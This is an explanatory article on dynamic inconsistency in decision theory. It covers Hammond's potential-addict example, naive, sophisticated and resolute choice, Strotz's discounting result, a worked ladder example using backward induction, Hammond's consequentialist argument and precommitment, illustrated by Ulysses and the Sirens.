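# Dynamic inconsistency in agents whose preferences shift with accumulated context

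## How choices that each seem right can add up to a rejected outcome

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when the plan an agent judges best at the start conflicts with what it judges best later, and nothing it has learned in between explains the difference. The simplest models in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its wants and beliefs, treat wants as fixed. Actual wants change, sometimes because of what the agent has already done. For example, trying a drug or taking a job can change what a person wants next. Each choice can then seem right to the person making it, even though the choices together lead to an outcome that person would have rejected at the start.

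The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses a broader term, "dynamic choice problem", for any series of choices that serves an agent's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Such a series is most puzzling when the agent keeps some large concerns throughout. If an agent changes so much that no such concerns survive, inconsistency over time may be unavoidable. Philosophers and economists disagree about what an agent with shifting preferences should do, and some deny that it has made any mistake.

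### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond gave the standard example in 1976, and Lotito retells it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A person is considering whether to try an addictive drug, and there are three possible outcomes. In *a*, the person takes the drug while it is harmless and then stops. In *b*, the person becomes addicted and suffers serious damage to health. In *c*, the person never starts. Beforehand, the person likes *a* best, then *c*, then *b*. But anyone who starts will become addicted, and an addict prefers *b* to *a*.

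Hammond's example contains only rankings. The numbers below are an invented illustration, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| Outcome | Value at the start | Value after starting |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: try the drug, then stop | 10 | 4 |
| *b*: become addicted | 0 | 7 |
| *c*: never start | 6 | no longer reachable |

The numbers can be compared within a column, but comparing them across columns would take a further argument. It does not follow that addiction is better than abstaining just because *b* scores 7 after starting and *c* scores 6 at the start.

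Decision theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, a diagram that shows choice points (nodes), chance events and final outcomes in the order in which they can occur. The addict's tree has two nodes. At the first, the person either refuses the drug, which leads to *c*, or starts, which leads to the second node. There the person either stops, which leads to *a*, or continues, which leads to *b*. A plan specifies what to choose at every node the person may reach. This tree has no chance events, so each of the three plans follows a single path to a different outcome. When a tree includes chance events, a plan must cover every way they could turn out.

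The agent's context, or history, at a decision node is everything it has chosen and experienced up to that point. Its evaluation at a context is its ranking of the outcomes it can still reach. At the first node, the agent has not used drugs, and it ranks the outcomes *a*, *c*, *b* from best to worst. At the second node, it has started using drugs and can no longer reach *c*, and it ranks *b* above *a*.

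At the first node, the plan "start, then stop" has the highest value, 10, so the person starts. At the second node, stopping is worth 4 and continuing is worth 7, so the person continues. The result is *b*, which at the start was worth 0, less than either starting and then stopping (10) or refusing the drug (6). Both choices followed the person's ranking at the time. The person failed only to consider, at the first node, what they would choose at the second.

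### What dynamic consistency requires

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still judged best, for what remains of it, at every later node it reaches. To put this in symbols, write *u*(*p*, *h*) for the value of plan *p* as the agent evaluates it in context *h*, and *h*₀ for the context at the start. Let *p*\* be a plan that is best at the start:

*u*(*p*\*, *h*₀) ≥ *u*(*p*, *h*₀) for every available plan *p*.

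Now let *h* be any later context that *p*\* can lead to, and let *r* be the part of *p*\* that remains to be carried out there. Dynamic consistency holds if, in every such context,

*u*(*r*, *h*) ≥ *u*(*q*, *h*) for every course of action *q* still open at *h*.

For the potential addict, the plan "start, then stop" meets the first condition because its value, 10, exceeds the alternatives' values of 6 and 0. After starting, the rest of the plan is to stop, but stopping is then worth 4 and continuing is worth 7, so the plan fails the second condition.

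This is a condition on evaluations, but writers on the subject also use "consistent" in other senses. Lotito calls an agent consistent if it does what it planned to do. An agent can manage that while its evaluations still conflict, for example by planning only what it knows it will carry out. Some of Hammond's later work uses a still weaker sense, in which no behaviour could be inconsistent because any path through a tree carries out some plan step by step. A person who starts and then continues has followed the plan "start, then continue". Hammond's more demanding notion is coherence, which holds when an agent who ignores its later change of mind and an agent who foresees it arrive at the same result. Coherence fails in the addict's case because the agent who ignores the change becomes addicted, while the agent who foresees it never starts.

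### Learning, history-dependent enjoyment and preference shift

People change course for many reasons, most of which don't involve inconsistency. The most common is learning something new. Suppose the person starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and a doctor then discovers that sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. Continuing now looks better than stopping because the person has new information, not because their aims have changed.

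A full plan can account for such news in advance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withdrawal is dangerous for one person in ten, that for such a person stopping is worth −5 and continuing 0, and that a test after the first trial shows who is at risk. The best plan is to start, take the test, and stop unless the result is bad. Its average value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, against 8.5 for stopping whatever the test shows and 6 for never starting. Someone who gets the bad result will continue and end up with *b*, which is worse than *c*. This person gambled and lost but followed the plan throughout, so a bad outcome is poor evidence of dynamic inconsistency.

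In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. If you are indifferent between two lottery tickets and then learn that the left one has won, you will prefer it. That preference derives from your existing wish to win and the new fact. A fundamental preference does not rest on any further preference, and changes in fundamental preferences are much harder to handle in decision theory.

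An agent may also learn something about itself. *Preference Discovery*, by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, models people who have to find out by experience what they like. They reverse earlier choices while they learn, and they may settle on preferences that do not match their true tastes, because trying something new means giving up something familiar. Someone who tries the drug and finds it more pleasant than expected could be an example.

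News can also change what a person wants without working as evidence. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after learning of a death from a letter. The letter conveys information, but it gives no reason to think that parties have become less enjoyable or worthwhile. A preference shift is therefore a change in the ranking that new information does not explain, even if new information triggered it.

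A second case that only resembles dynamic inconsistency arises when the past affects what the agent enjoys, but the agent has allowed for this all along. Suppose the person knows before starting that the body adapts to the drug, so that stopping will be miserable and continuing pleasant. They score whole histories with those effects included, giving 7 to *b*, 6 to *c* and 4 to *a*, both before and after starting. This person plans to start and continue, and does so. Their taste for the drug at the second node depends heavily on the first choice, but their ranking of complete histories does not change, so the original plan never looks wrong to them.

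Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a gentler example. Someone prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, but prefers the train at ninety. This person may have wanted the same thing all along, whatever gives the most physical pleasure, while ageing changed which ride provides it. Some economists hold that every apparent shift in preference can be explained this way. The explanation works less well when there is no obvious common aim, and Pettigrew doubts that one underlies the change that parenthood brings.

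The potential addict in Hammond's version fits neither description. The person learns nothing new at the second node, and the outcomes *a* and *b* are the same, with withdrawal and ill health already included in them. Only the person's ranking of them has changed. At the start, the potential addict would not have approved of the later choice, whereas the people in the last two variations would have approved of what they later did in the circumstances they met.

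Even so, a shift in preferences upsets a plan only when the person comes to prefer another option to what remains of it. If *a* had fallen from 10 to 8 after the person started, with *b* at 7, the person would still have stopped, despite the large change in evaluation. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) give conditions under which consumers whose tastes change settle on the same plan whether they ignore the change or foresee it, and a single unchanging set of tastes could also have produced that plan. They call such preferences effectively consistent.

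These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because an addict whose ranking flipped and one who planned on addiction both start and continue. Knowing the person's earlier intentions helps, but even a recorded change of mind may reflect learning. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) examine the problem formally in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* and conclude that the choice reversals researchers commonly observe do not by themselves refute time-consistent preferences.

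### Shifts that come with time and shifts that come with choice

Preferences can shift just because time passes. Robert Strotz, the economist who started the modern discussion in 1956, considered a consumer whose tastes depend on the date. The familiar example is a person who prefers a larger, later reward until the smaller, earlier one is close. Pettigrew adds slower changes with no particular cause, such as when some people's politics drift from left to right as they age. Economists call such shifts exogenous, meaning that the agent's own choices don't cause them.

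Other shifts are endogenous, meaning that the agent brings them about. A person who values independence may join the police knowing that recruits tend to adopt their colleagues' more conformist values. Pettigrew also describes a small case with the same structure as Hammond's. At one o'clock, he prefers spending five minutes on social media to not logging on, and prefers not logging on to spending half an hour there. If he logs on, then five minutes later he will most want the half hour; otherwise, his ranking will not change. By 1.31 he will have his original ranking either way.

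An agent can avoid a preference shift that depends on its own choices. A potential addict who refuses the drug, for example, continues to prefer refusal to addiction. But if the craving will arrive next week regardless of what the person does today, and the drug will still be on offer then, refusing today won't protect them, because they will want the drug as much as if they had accepted it.

Hammond nevertheless dropped the distinction. According to Lotito, Hammond took the essential problem to be that preferences reverse, and that the agent might have chosen something quite different, such as *c*, had it anticipated the reversal. This problem arises whatever causes the reversal. A decision tree can treat both cases the same way because only one path leads to each node, so the node fixes both the date and everything the agent has done. One can record that the agent prefers *b* to *a* at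 the second node and work out the consequences without deciding whether the passage of time or the drug produced that preference. The framework therefore also suits agents whose preferences change as they accumulate experience, where the effects of time and past choices are hard to separate.

Saying only that "preferences reversed over time" omits two facts. If the shift depends on the agent's choice, the agent would prefer *b* only on the branch where they have started, which a tree with an evaluation at each node shows. The statement also omits how long the new preferences last. The wish for half an hour online lasts about as long as the half hour, whereas an addict's or a police officer's new preferences may last for decades.

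### Reversals and bad sequences without any shift

A series of choices can go wrong even if the agent's preferences never change. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent with circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) may pay to trade its way back to what it started with.

Reasonable choices can also lead to a rejected outcome when an agent's values don't rank two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they are not equally good either. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and he may just as reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back there is definitely worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust.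 His two permissible choices have produced an outcome worse than one he could have had, even though his values did not change.

A more technical case concerns attitudes to risk and comes from a paradox devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Lotito sets out two problems. In the first, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both problems, the agent picks either a sure $1 million or a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and has an 11% chance of receiving its pick. The remaining 89% pays $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second.

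If the agent can wait to choose until it knows that the 11% event has happened, the 89% branch is gone and the two problems are identical. An agent that disregards the lost branch will then make the same choice in both, which contradicts one of its two original preferences. That preference reverses even though the agent's liking for money and attitude to risk have not changed.

The conflict arises because the agent disregards the branch it missed. Decision theorists call the underlying principle separability, meaning that a choice at a node should depend only on what can still be reached from that node. In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank list separability and dynamic consistency as distinct principles for decision trees. An agent with the usual Allais preferences could therefore keep both plans if it took the missed branch into account in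 its later choice. The potential addict's problem is different because that person's ranking of the outcomes themselves has reversed.

### Where each way of choosing leads

Decision theorists distinguish several ways an agent may deal with a predictable shift. In naive choice, which Lotito calls myopic, the agent starts on the plan that now looks best without asking whether it will later depart from that plan. The naive person in Hammond's example sets out for *a*, changes course at the second node and ends with *b*.

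Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and picking the best plan among those one will carry out. The sophisticated person foresees that starting will lead to continuing and so rules out *a*. That leaves *b*, worth 0 at the start, and *c*, worth 6, so the person chooses *c* and never takes the drug.

Resolute choice means adopting the plan judged best at the start and following it even where one would otherwise choose differently. The resolute person starts, reaches the second node, and stops there despite now preferring *b*, so the outcome is *a*. Hammond's 1976 discussion compared only the naive and the sophisticated agent, and the philosopher Edward McClennen later developed the resolute alternative. Resolute choice is the most contentious of the three because it requires the agent to act against the preference it has at the second node.

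Precommitment changes the agent's later options rather than their way of choosing. It removes some of those options or makes them less attractive, so that the later self cannot or will not depart from the plan. In Pettigrew's social media case, he can install an app at 12.59 that will log him off after five minutes. The potential addict might arrange for someone to cut off the supply after the first trial. If the arrangement works, the agent gets *a* with a net value of 10 − *k*, where *k* is the value lost by binding.

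Refusing the drug altogether resembles a precommitment too. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a person who would like to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break but will want a second as soon as the first is over. The sophisticated viewer leaves the television off, in effect giving up the first episode to prevent the second. Anyone able to stop after one episode could avoid the second without giving up the first. By refusing the drug, the potential addict loses the difference between *a* and *c*, which is 4 on the starting scale.

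That is a loss judged by the person's preferences at the first node, but the resolute person has done badly, with 4, and the naive person has done well, with 7, when judged by the preferences at the second node.

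## Looking ahead and choosing only what one will carry out

A sophisticated potential addict never takes the drug, even though at the first node they would rather try it and then stop. The argument for choosing this way is that someone who will continue once they have started cannot make themselves stop by deciding to beforehand, so they can only choose between addiction and abstaining.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, made this argument about a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period and may revise the plan at any date. The size of the stock limits which plans are possible. If the consumer would later abandon some of these plans, the choice narrows further, much as it would with a smaller budget. Strotz called the resulting strategy consistent planning, which means finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

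Strotz argued that if another plan is best today, it would be irrational to keep to the old one merely because it looked best yesterday. He also thought a person could rationally be at odds with their future self, provided they allow for the conflict. He called consumers who fail to notice the conflict spendthrifts, and those who plan around it thrifty.

He compared the consumer to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest divides the income and then dies, and the next brother takes over. Every head of the family knows his successor will favour different people. He can tie up the money in an irrevocable trust or give extra to his own favourites while he is in charge. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, describes the potential addict the same way, as one agent at the first node and a different one at the second. The sophisticated person recognises that they are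 playing a game against someone with other tastes.

This reasoning assumes that people act on whatever ranking they have when the time comes, which defenders of resolute choice deny. It also assumes that people cannot change their later options. Those who can have more plans to choose from.

### Which discounting avoids reversals

Strotz also worked out when a consumer has no need of such foresight. In his model, the value at date τ of a whole course of consumption is

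Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where *C*(*t*) is consumption at date *t*, *u* is the satisfaction it gives, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. A person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday or because the day is near. The birthday matters equally from any distance, so it belongs in *u*. Nearness changes as the day approaches, so it belongs in λ.

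Take two dates, one and two years away. Today their weights are λ(1) and λ(2). A year from now the same dates will be zero and one year away, with weights λ(0) and λ(1). The consumer will divide goods between them in the same way on both occasions only if λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0). The same must hold for every other pair of neighbouring dates. If λ(0) is 1 and the constant ratio is *k*, then

λ(*n*) = *k*ⁿ.

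Each further year of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion. Economists call this exponential discounting, and Strotz called it the harmony case. He saw no reason to expect untrained people to discount this way, and supposed that most are born giving extra weight to the near future.

A common way to model that extra weight is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, call the most popular model of dynamically inconsistent choice in applied economics. Immediate satisfaction counts in full, and satisfaction *n* periods away is weighted by βδⁿ. Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 0.9, and a person can have a reward worth 10 after one period or a reward worth 15 after two. At first, the smaller reward is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 and the larger 0.5 × 0.81 × 15 = 6.075, so the person plans to wait. One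 period later, the smaller reward is immediate and worth 10, while the larger is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 15 = 6.75, so the person takes the smaller. If β were 1, the discounting would be exponential, and the larger reward would be worth 1.35 times as much as the smaller on both occasions.

Strotz's result allows *u* to depend on past consumption in any way, so a habit that the consumer has taken into account need not upset the plan. But *u* must not depend on the date from which the consumer judges the plan. Constant discounting therefore does not make a potential addict's choices consistent, because the addict ranks the same outcomes differently before and after starting.

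### Backward induction on a ladder

An invented example shows how foresight works over a longer series of choices. An agent stands on step 0 of a ladder with ten more steps above it. On each step it can either stop for good or climb to the next. Its taste for height grows as it climbs, so on step *k* its ideal height is *k* + 0.8. The value of finishing on step *x*, as the agent judges it on step *k*, is minus the squared distance from the ideal:

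*u*(*x*, *k*) = −(*x* − *k* − 0.8)².

On any step, the agent compares the same distances. Stopping there leaves it 0.8 below its ideal, which is worth −0.64. Finishing one step higher is worth −0.04, and finishing two steps higher is worth −1.44. It would therefore most like to climb one step and stop, but it would rather stay put than end up two steps higher.

At the start, then, the best plan is to climb to step 1 and stop, which is worth −0.04. The naive agent sets out on this plan. On step 1 its ideal has risen to 1.8, so the best plan is now to stop on step 2. It climbs again, and the same thing happens on every step until the ladder ends at step 10. The agent never intends to climb more than one further step, but it finishes at a point worth −(10 − 0.8)² = −84.64 by the starting evaluation.

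The sophisticated agent uses backward induction: it solves the tree from the last choices to the first, treating its predicted later choices as fixed. On step 10 it can only stop. On step 9 it would climb, because that takes it just one step up, to 10. Climbing from step 8 would therefore take it past 9 to 10, which is two steps up and worse than staying, so it would stop on 8. From step 7, it can therefore climb to 8 and expect to stop there. The table continues the calculation down to the start.

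| Step | Value of stopping | Where climbing would end | Value of climbing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.64 | no higher step | none | stop |
| 9 | −0.64 | 10 | −0.04 | climb |
| 8 | −0.64 | 10 | −1.44 | stop |
| 7 | −0.64 | 8 | −0.04 | climb |
| 6 | −0.64 | 8 | −1.44 | stop |
| 5 | −0.64 | 6 | −0.04 | climb |
| 4 | −0.64 | 6 | −1.44 | stop |
| 3 | −0.64 | 4 | −0.04 | climb |
| 2 | −0.64 | 4 | −1.44 | stop |
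| 1 | −0.64 | 2 | −0.04 | climb |
| 0 | −0.64 | 2 | −1.44 | stop |

The agent would stop on every even step and climb from every odd one. On step 0 it foresees that climbing would take it to step 2, so it stays. The outcome is worth −0.64, far better than the naive agent's −84.64 but worse than the −0.04 it would have had on step 1.

If the ladder has nine steps instead of ten, the agent must stop on 9, so it would climb from 8, stop on 7, climb from 6, and so on down. The pattern shifts by one, and the agent would now stop on every odd step. It can therefore follow its best plan, which is to climb from 0 to 1 and stop there. The naive agent finishes on step 9, worth −67.24.

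So whether the sophisticated agent takes the first step depends on whether the ladder has nine steps or ten, even though it doesn't want to go near the top of either. The top step determines what the agent would do one step below it, which determines what it would do one step below that, and so on down to the start. This is not specific to the figure 0.8. If the ideal were *k* + 1.2, the stopping places would be three steps apart instead of two, but they would still depend on the top step.

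The dependence remains when the agent is unsure how long the ladder is. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to there being a tenth step, and will find out only on step 9. On step 8, climbing then has an average value of −0.04(1 − *p*) − 1.44*p*, or −0.04 − 1.4*p*, which beats stopping if *p* is below 3/7, about 43%. The agent then reaches step 1, as it would on a nine-step ladder, but if *p* is above 3/7 it never leaves step 0. A small change in *p* can therefore reverse the agent's first choice, even though it does not expect to reach the tenth step.

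### When foresight changes the result

Both climbers are consistent in the weak sense that Lotito finds in Hammond, since even the naive climber on ten steps has in effect carried out the plan "climb to the top". But their choices are not coherent, because the naive climber ends on 10 and the other on 0 on the longer ladder, and they end on 9 and 1 on the shorter one. They end on the same step only when the ladder has a single step.

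Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, makes the same point by separating planned behaviour from actual behaviour. A person may draw up a new plan at every node, but only the next move of each plan ever takes effect. Planned behaviour is typically inconsistent, but Hammond calls this irrelevant because the moves people actually make are consistent by construction. That is a fair description of behaviour, but it leaves out the problem that the climber's moves lead somewhere it did not want to go when it started.

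Agreement between naive and sophisticated choice doesn't prove that preferences are consistent over time. The economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that the two can coincide even when a consumer's tastes change. He showed this for a special case in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

Suppose such a consumer has 120 units to spend over three periods and always gives the present a weight of 1 and each later period a weight of 0.5. The best initial plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, giving 60, 30 and 30. After spending 60, the naive consumer now gives the second period a weight of 1 and the third 0.5, and so divides the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. The sophisticated consumer knows from the start that the later self will spend two-thirds of whatever is left. But with logarithmic satisfaction,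 that fixed split lowers the value of any remainder by the same amount, so the sophisticated consumer has no reason to leave more or less than the naive one and also spends 60, then 40, then 20.

Foresight makes no difference in this example, although at the start both consumers would have preferred to spend 60, 30 and 30. Their spending looks like that of someone with stable tastes who gives the three periods weights of 3, 2 and 1, so it fits what Selden and Wei call effective consistency. With other utility functions, foresight can lead a consumer to save more or less than a naive one.

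Pollak also corrected a mistake in Strotz's work. Strotz had concluded that a consistent planner who decides continuously should discount at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which their true weight falls at the present moment. To derive this, he let the planner rearrange consumption within each short interval but held the interval's total fixed. A real consumer also decides how much to leave for later. Pollak included that decision and then shortened the intervals. In the logarithmic case, this produced the naive path rather than the one Strotz's formula gives.

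### The argument from consequences

So far, foresight has been advice for an agent whose evaluations already conflict. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, took up the more basic question of what a rule for choosing must look like if only consequences matter. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out the argument for cases with known probabilities. The argument concerns a rule that specifies the acceptable choices at every node of a decision tree, and it has three main premises.

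Under *unrestricted domain*, the rule must cover every finite decision tree that can be built from a given set of consequences, including trees that nobody is likely to face.

*Consistency in subtrees.* The part of a decision tree that starts at any given node is itself a decision tree. The rule must recommend the same choices in this subtree whether the agent faces it alone or reaches it from earlier in the larger tree. In symbols, let β(*T*, *m*) be the set of acceptable choices at node *m* of tree *T*, and let *T*(*n*) be the subtree that starts at node *n*. Then β(*T*(*n*), *m*) = β(*T*, *m*) whenever *n* is *m* itself or an earlier node on the path to *m*.

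*Consequentialism.* Every way of going through a tree leads to some consequence, or to a lottery over consequences if there are chance events. Call the set of all these possible results *F*(*T*), and the set of results that can follow from obeying the rule Φ(*T*). If two trees offer the same possible results, the rule must lead to the same chosen results in both:

if *F*(*T*) = *F*(*T*′), then Φ(*T*) = Φ(*T*′).

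The agent then does the same thing whatever the shape of the decision tree, whether it decides all at once or in stages. Hammond traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In their theory of games, a player may make moves one at a time or hand an umpire a complete strategy at the start, and they held that the choice should not affect the analysis.

An example that Hammond takes from the statistician Leonard Savage shows the appeal of the premise. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio put in, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference looks small beside the price of the car. But he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Buying the radio with the car or afterwards would leave him with the same car, radio and bank balance, so the order of the decisions seems a poor reason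 to choose differently.

The three premises imply that the agent must choose as if it had a complete and transitive ordering, meaning that it can compare any two options and its comparisons never run in a circle. Suppose instead that an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and must choose one of the three. If it picks A, consider a tree in which it first either takes B or moves on to a choice between A and C. The possible results are still A, B and C, so by consequentialism A must remain acceptable. The agent can get A only by choosing it over C at the second node. By consistency in subtrees, it would then also choose A over C when it faced only those two, which contradicts its preference for C. Similar trees rule out B and C.

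The premises also entail the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be lotteries, and let α be a probability above 0 and no greater than 1. The axiom requires that

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if α*p* + (1 − α)*r* is at least as good as α*q* + (1 − α)*r*.

Here α*p* + (1 − α)*r* means getting *p* with probability α and *r* otherwise. Two trees show why the axiom follows. In the first, chance moves before the agent does. With probability 1 − α the agent gets *r*, and with probability α it reaches a node where it chooses between *p* and *q*. In the second, the agent chooses between the two mixtures before chance moves. Both trees offer the same two overall lotteries, so the agent must choose the same way in both. In the first tree, the agent chooses in a subtree containing only *p* and *q*, and it must choose there as it would if *r* had never been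 possible. Its choice between the mixtures must therefore match its choice between *p* and *q*.

The usual preferences in Allais's paradox break this axiom, because most people change their pick when only the prize on the 89% branch differs.

This proof relies heavily on some further conditions. Hammond removes any chance branch with zero probability, because otherwise the rule could recommend anything there without affecting the results. The proof also treats a two-stage lottery as equal to the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, stresses that this step is an assumption, one that people in experiments often violate.

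The premises also do not imply expected utility, the standard theory in which an agent gives each outcome a number and maximises the average. Someone might always take the lottery with the higher chance of the best prize, however slight the difference, and compare the chances of the second-best prize only to break ties. This person satisfies all three premises, but no set of numbers represents their preferences. Hammond adds a continuity condition to exclude such cases. Roughly, if a choice is acceptable for a series of probabilities that approach some limit, it must still be acceptable at the limit.

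### Where separability enters

The premise of consistency in subtrees contains the principle of separability, because it makes the choice at a node depend only on what can still follow. Hammond regards the premise as almost a tautology. An agent that has reached a node faces only the rest of the tree, and an earlier recommendation gives the agent no reason to follow it unless the agent remembers it as a resolution that matters in its own right.

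Critics challenge that point, and Etchart-Vincent shows that an agent that violates the independence axiom but otherwise has well-behaved preferences cannot multiply out probabilities, respect separability and always act on its original best plan all at once. A sophisticated chooser gives up the best plan, whereas a resolute chooser, as McClennen proposed, gives up separability. Hammond's theorem shows that the premises conflict with Allais's preferences, but it can't establish which of them should be given up.

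Hammond gives a reason for ignoring options that are no longer available, using an example with incomplete preferences. In it, *a* is better than *c* and *b* is better than *d*, but no other pair is comparable. At one node the agent can choose *a* or *d*, and at another *b* or *c*. To avoid *d* at the first node, the agent must remember that it passed up *b*, the only option better than *d*. But if lost options count, the agent may also have passed up something better than *a* before this tree began, so it would need to know about every larger tree that contains this one. This is a real drawback of giving up separability, though mainly for rules that make an agent search its whole past. It is less of a problem for an agent that only needs to recall a plan made that morning.

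### What it implies for an agent whose ranking shifts

The potential addict's problem involves no lotteries, so the difficulty comes from the ordering rather than the independence axiom. If the person could make a single decision at the start, they would choose *a*, trying the drug and stopping. When they must decide in two stages, the naive person ends up with *b* and the sophisticated person with *c*. The possible outcomes are the same and only the shape of the tree differs, so both ways of choosing violate consequentialism by Hammond's standard. Both satisfy his version of consistency in subtrees, because either kind of agent would continue after starting, whether that choice is considered alone or as part of the whole tree.

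On a ladder with nine steps, the sophisticated agent finishes on 1 when it could have stayed on 0. Adding a tenth step makes it stay on 0, even though the added outcome, finishing on 10, is the worst by the starting evaluation and the agent doesn't choose it. No ordering of the outcomes could produce this switch, since whichever of 0 and 1 ranked higher would do so on both ladders.

Sophisticated choice still follows a narrower rule. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, show that if a sophisticated agent with changing tastes would not take an option when it arose, removing that option must not affect the agent's earlier decisions. The rule doesn't cover the tenth step, because an agent on step 9 would take it, even though the agent never gets there.

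This also gives an outside observer something to test. An agent that stops on step 0 may simply prefer it to step 1, or may fear going too far. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that a plan the agent abandons, or never tries, doesn't show in its actions, so they look for patterns across choices from several sets of options. Seeing the agent on both ladders would show that it does not simply prefer step 0 to step 1.

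On a modest reading, the argument shows that no single ranking of outcomes can account for such an agent's choices, and that theories which assume one, including expected utility theory, do not apply to the agent as a whole. A stronger reading is that the agent should have stable preferences, but an agent at step 0 cannot meet that requirement by choosing differently. The argument does not favour naive over sophisticated choice, since both approaches fail.

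One can also escape the verdict by describing consequences more finely. Hammond allows a consequence to include anything that matters to the choice, such as a broken resolution. If "stopping after becoming an addict" is a different consequence from "stopping because of a decision made at the start", the two trees no longer offer the same results and the rule may treat them differently. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if there is no limit on such additions, and he thinks the useful dispute is about what should count as a consequence. The strength of the argument against a shifting agent then depends on how finely one may describe its outcomes, which the three premises don't settle.

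### The limits of looking ahead

Backward induction depends on the agent predicting its own later choices accurately. On the nine-step ladder, the sophisticated agent climbs to step 1 because it expects to stop there. Suppose there is a probability *q* that it will become naive on arrival and climb to the top. The expected value of leaving step 0 is then −0.04(1 − *q*) − 67.24*q*, which equals −0.04 − 67.2*q*. Staying on step 0 is worth −0.64, so climbing is better only if *q* is below 1 in 112, and even an agent that is 99% sure it will stop at step 1 should stay on step 0.

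This sensitivity comes partly from the squared distances, which penalize a long overshoot heavily. But looking ahead is difficult in general, because the agent must predict both its next ranking and what that later self will predict about the selves after it. An agent that always avoids a risky branch also learns little about how it would have behaved there.

Some problems have no best plan. Suppose a consumer wants to save as much as possible but knows that savings of more than 50 will tempt their later self into a spending spree. At exactly 50, the later self is indifferent. If it would go on the spree at 50, the consumer should save less than 50, but 49 is worse than 49.9, which is worse than 49.99, and so on. If the later self breaks the tie by saving, the best plan is to save exactly 50. A theorist can assume this in a short problem, but with more periods, a tie-break that suits one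 earlier self may not suit another.

Building on a 1973 example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the problem can be unavoidable. They assume that consumers may choose any amount between 0 and 1 in each period and that, after any history, there are two nearly identical paths, one that the consumer would like to commit to and one that the consumer would later choose. Under these assumptions, the quasi-hyperbolic model cannot give a well-behaved account of choice over more than three periods. The problem does not arise if the number of possible amounts is finite. Gul and Pesendorfer also show that a different, well-behaved model can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory, so the failure matters more for the theory than for describing behaviour.

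Even where such plans exist, there may be more than one. If the ladder has no top, backward induction has no last step to start from, and two opposite predictions are both self-fulfilling. If the agent expects to stop on even steps and climb from odd ones, doing so is best on every step, and it stays on step 0. If it expects to stop on odd steps and climb from even ones, doing so is also best on every step, and it reaches step 1. The agent's initial preferences favor the second pattern, but on step 1 it would prefer the first, which would let it climb to step 2 and stay there.

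Foresight can also lead an agent to an outcome that is worse from every standpoint than another it could have reached. Etchart-Vincent calls sophisticated choice a second-best procedure because an agent that discards the plans it would abandon may discard better plans than it keeps. On the ten-step ladder, the agent stays on step 0, although finishing on step 1 would be closer to its ideal as judged from every step. It rules out stopping on step 1 because, once there, it would want to climb further. It would still rather finish on step 1 than on step 0, but step 0 would no longer be an option, so it would compare step 1 only with step 2.

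## Binding oneself in advance

On the ten-step ladder, the sophisticated agent stays at the bottom because it knows it would not stop on step 1. If it could block the way up from step 1 before setting out, it could climb one step and remain there. This kind of precommitment removes a branch from the decision tree, so the outcome no longer depends on a later evaluation that the agent cannot rely on.

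The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows the song will make him want to go to them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The ropes let him hear the song and survive. Without them, a naive Ulysses would listen and die, while a sophisticated one would avoid the Sirens and never hear the song.

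Strotz's article and the economist Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) both open with the Sirens passage from the *Odyssey*. The political scientist Jon Elster built a theory of imperfect rationality around Ulysses, who knows he cannot trust himself to resist the Sirens' song and can act on that knowledge beforehand.

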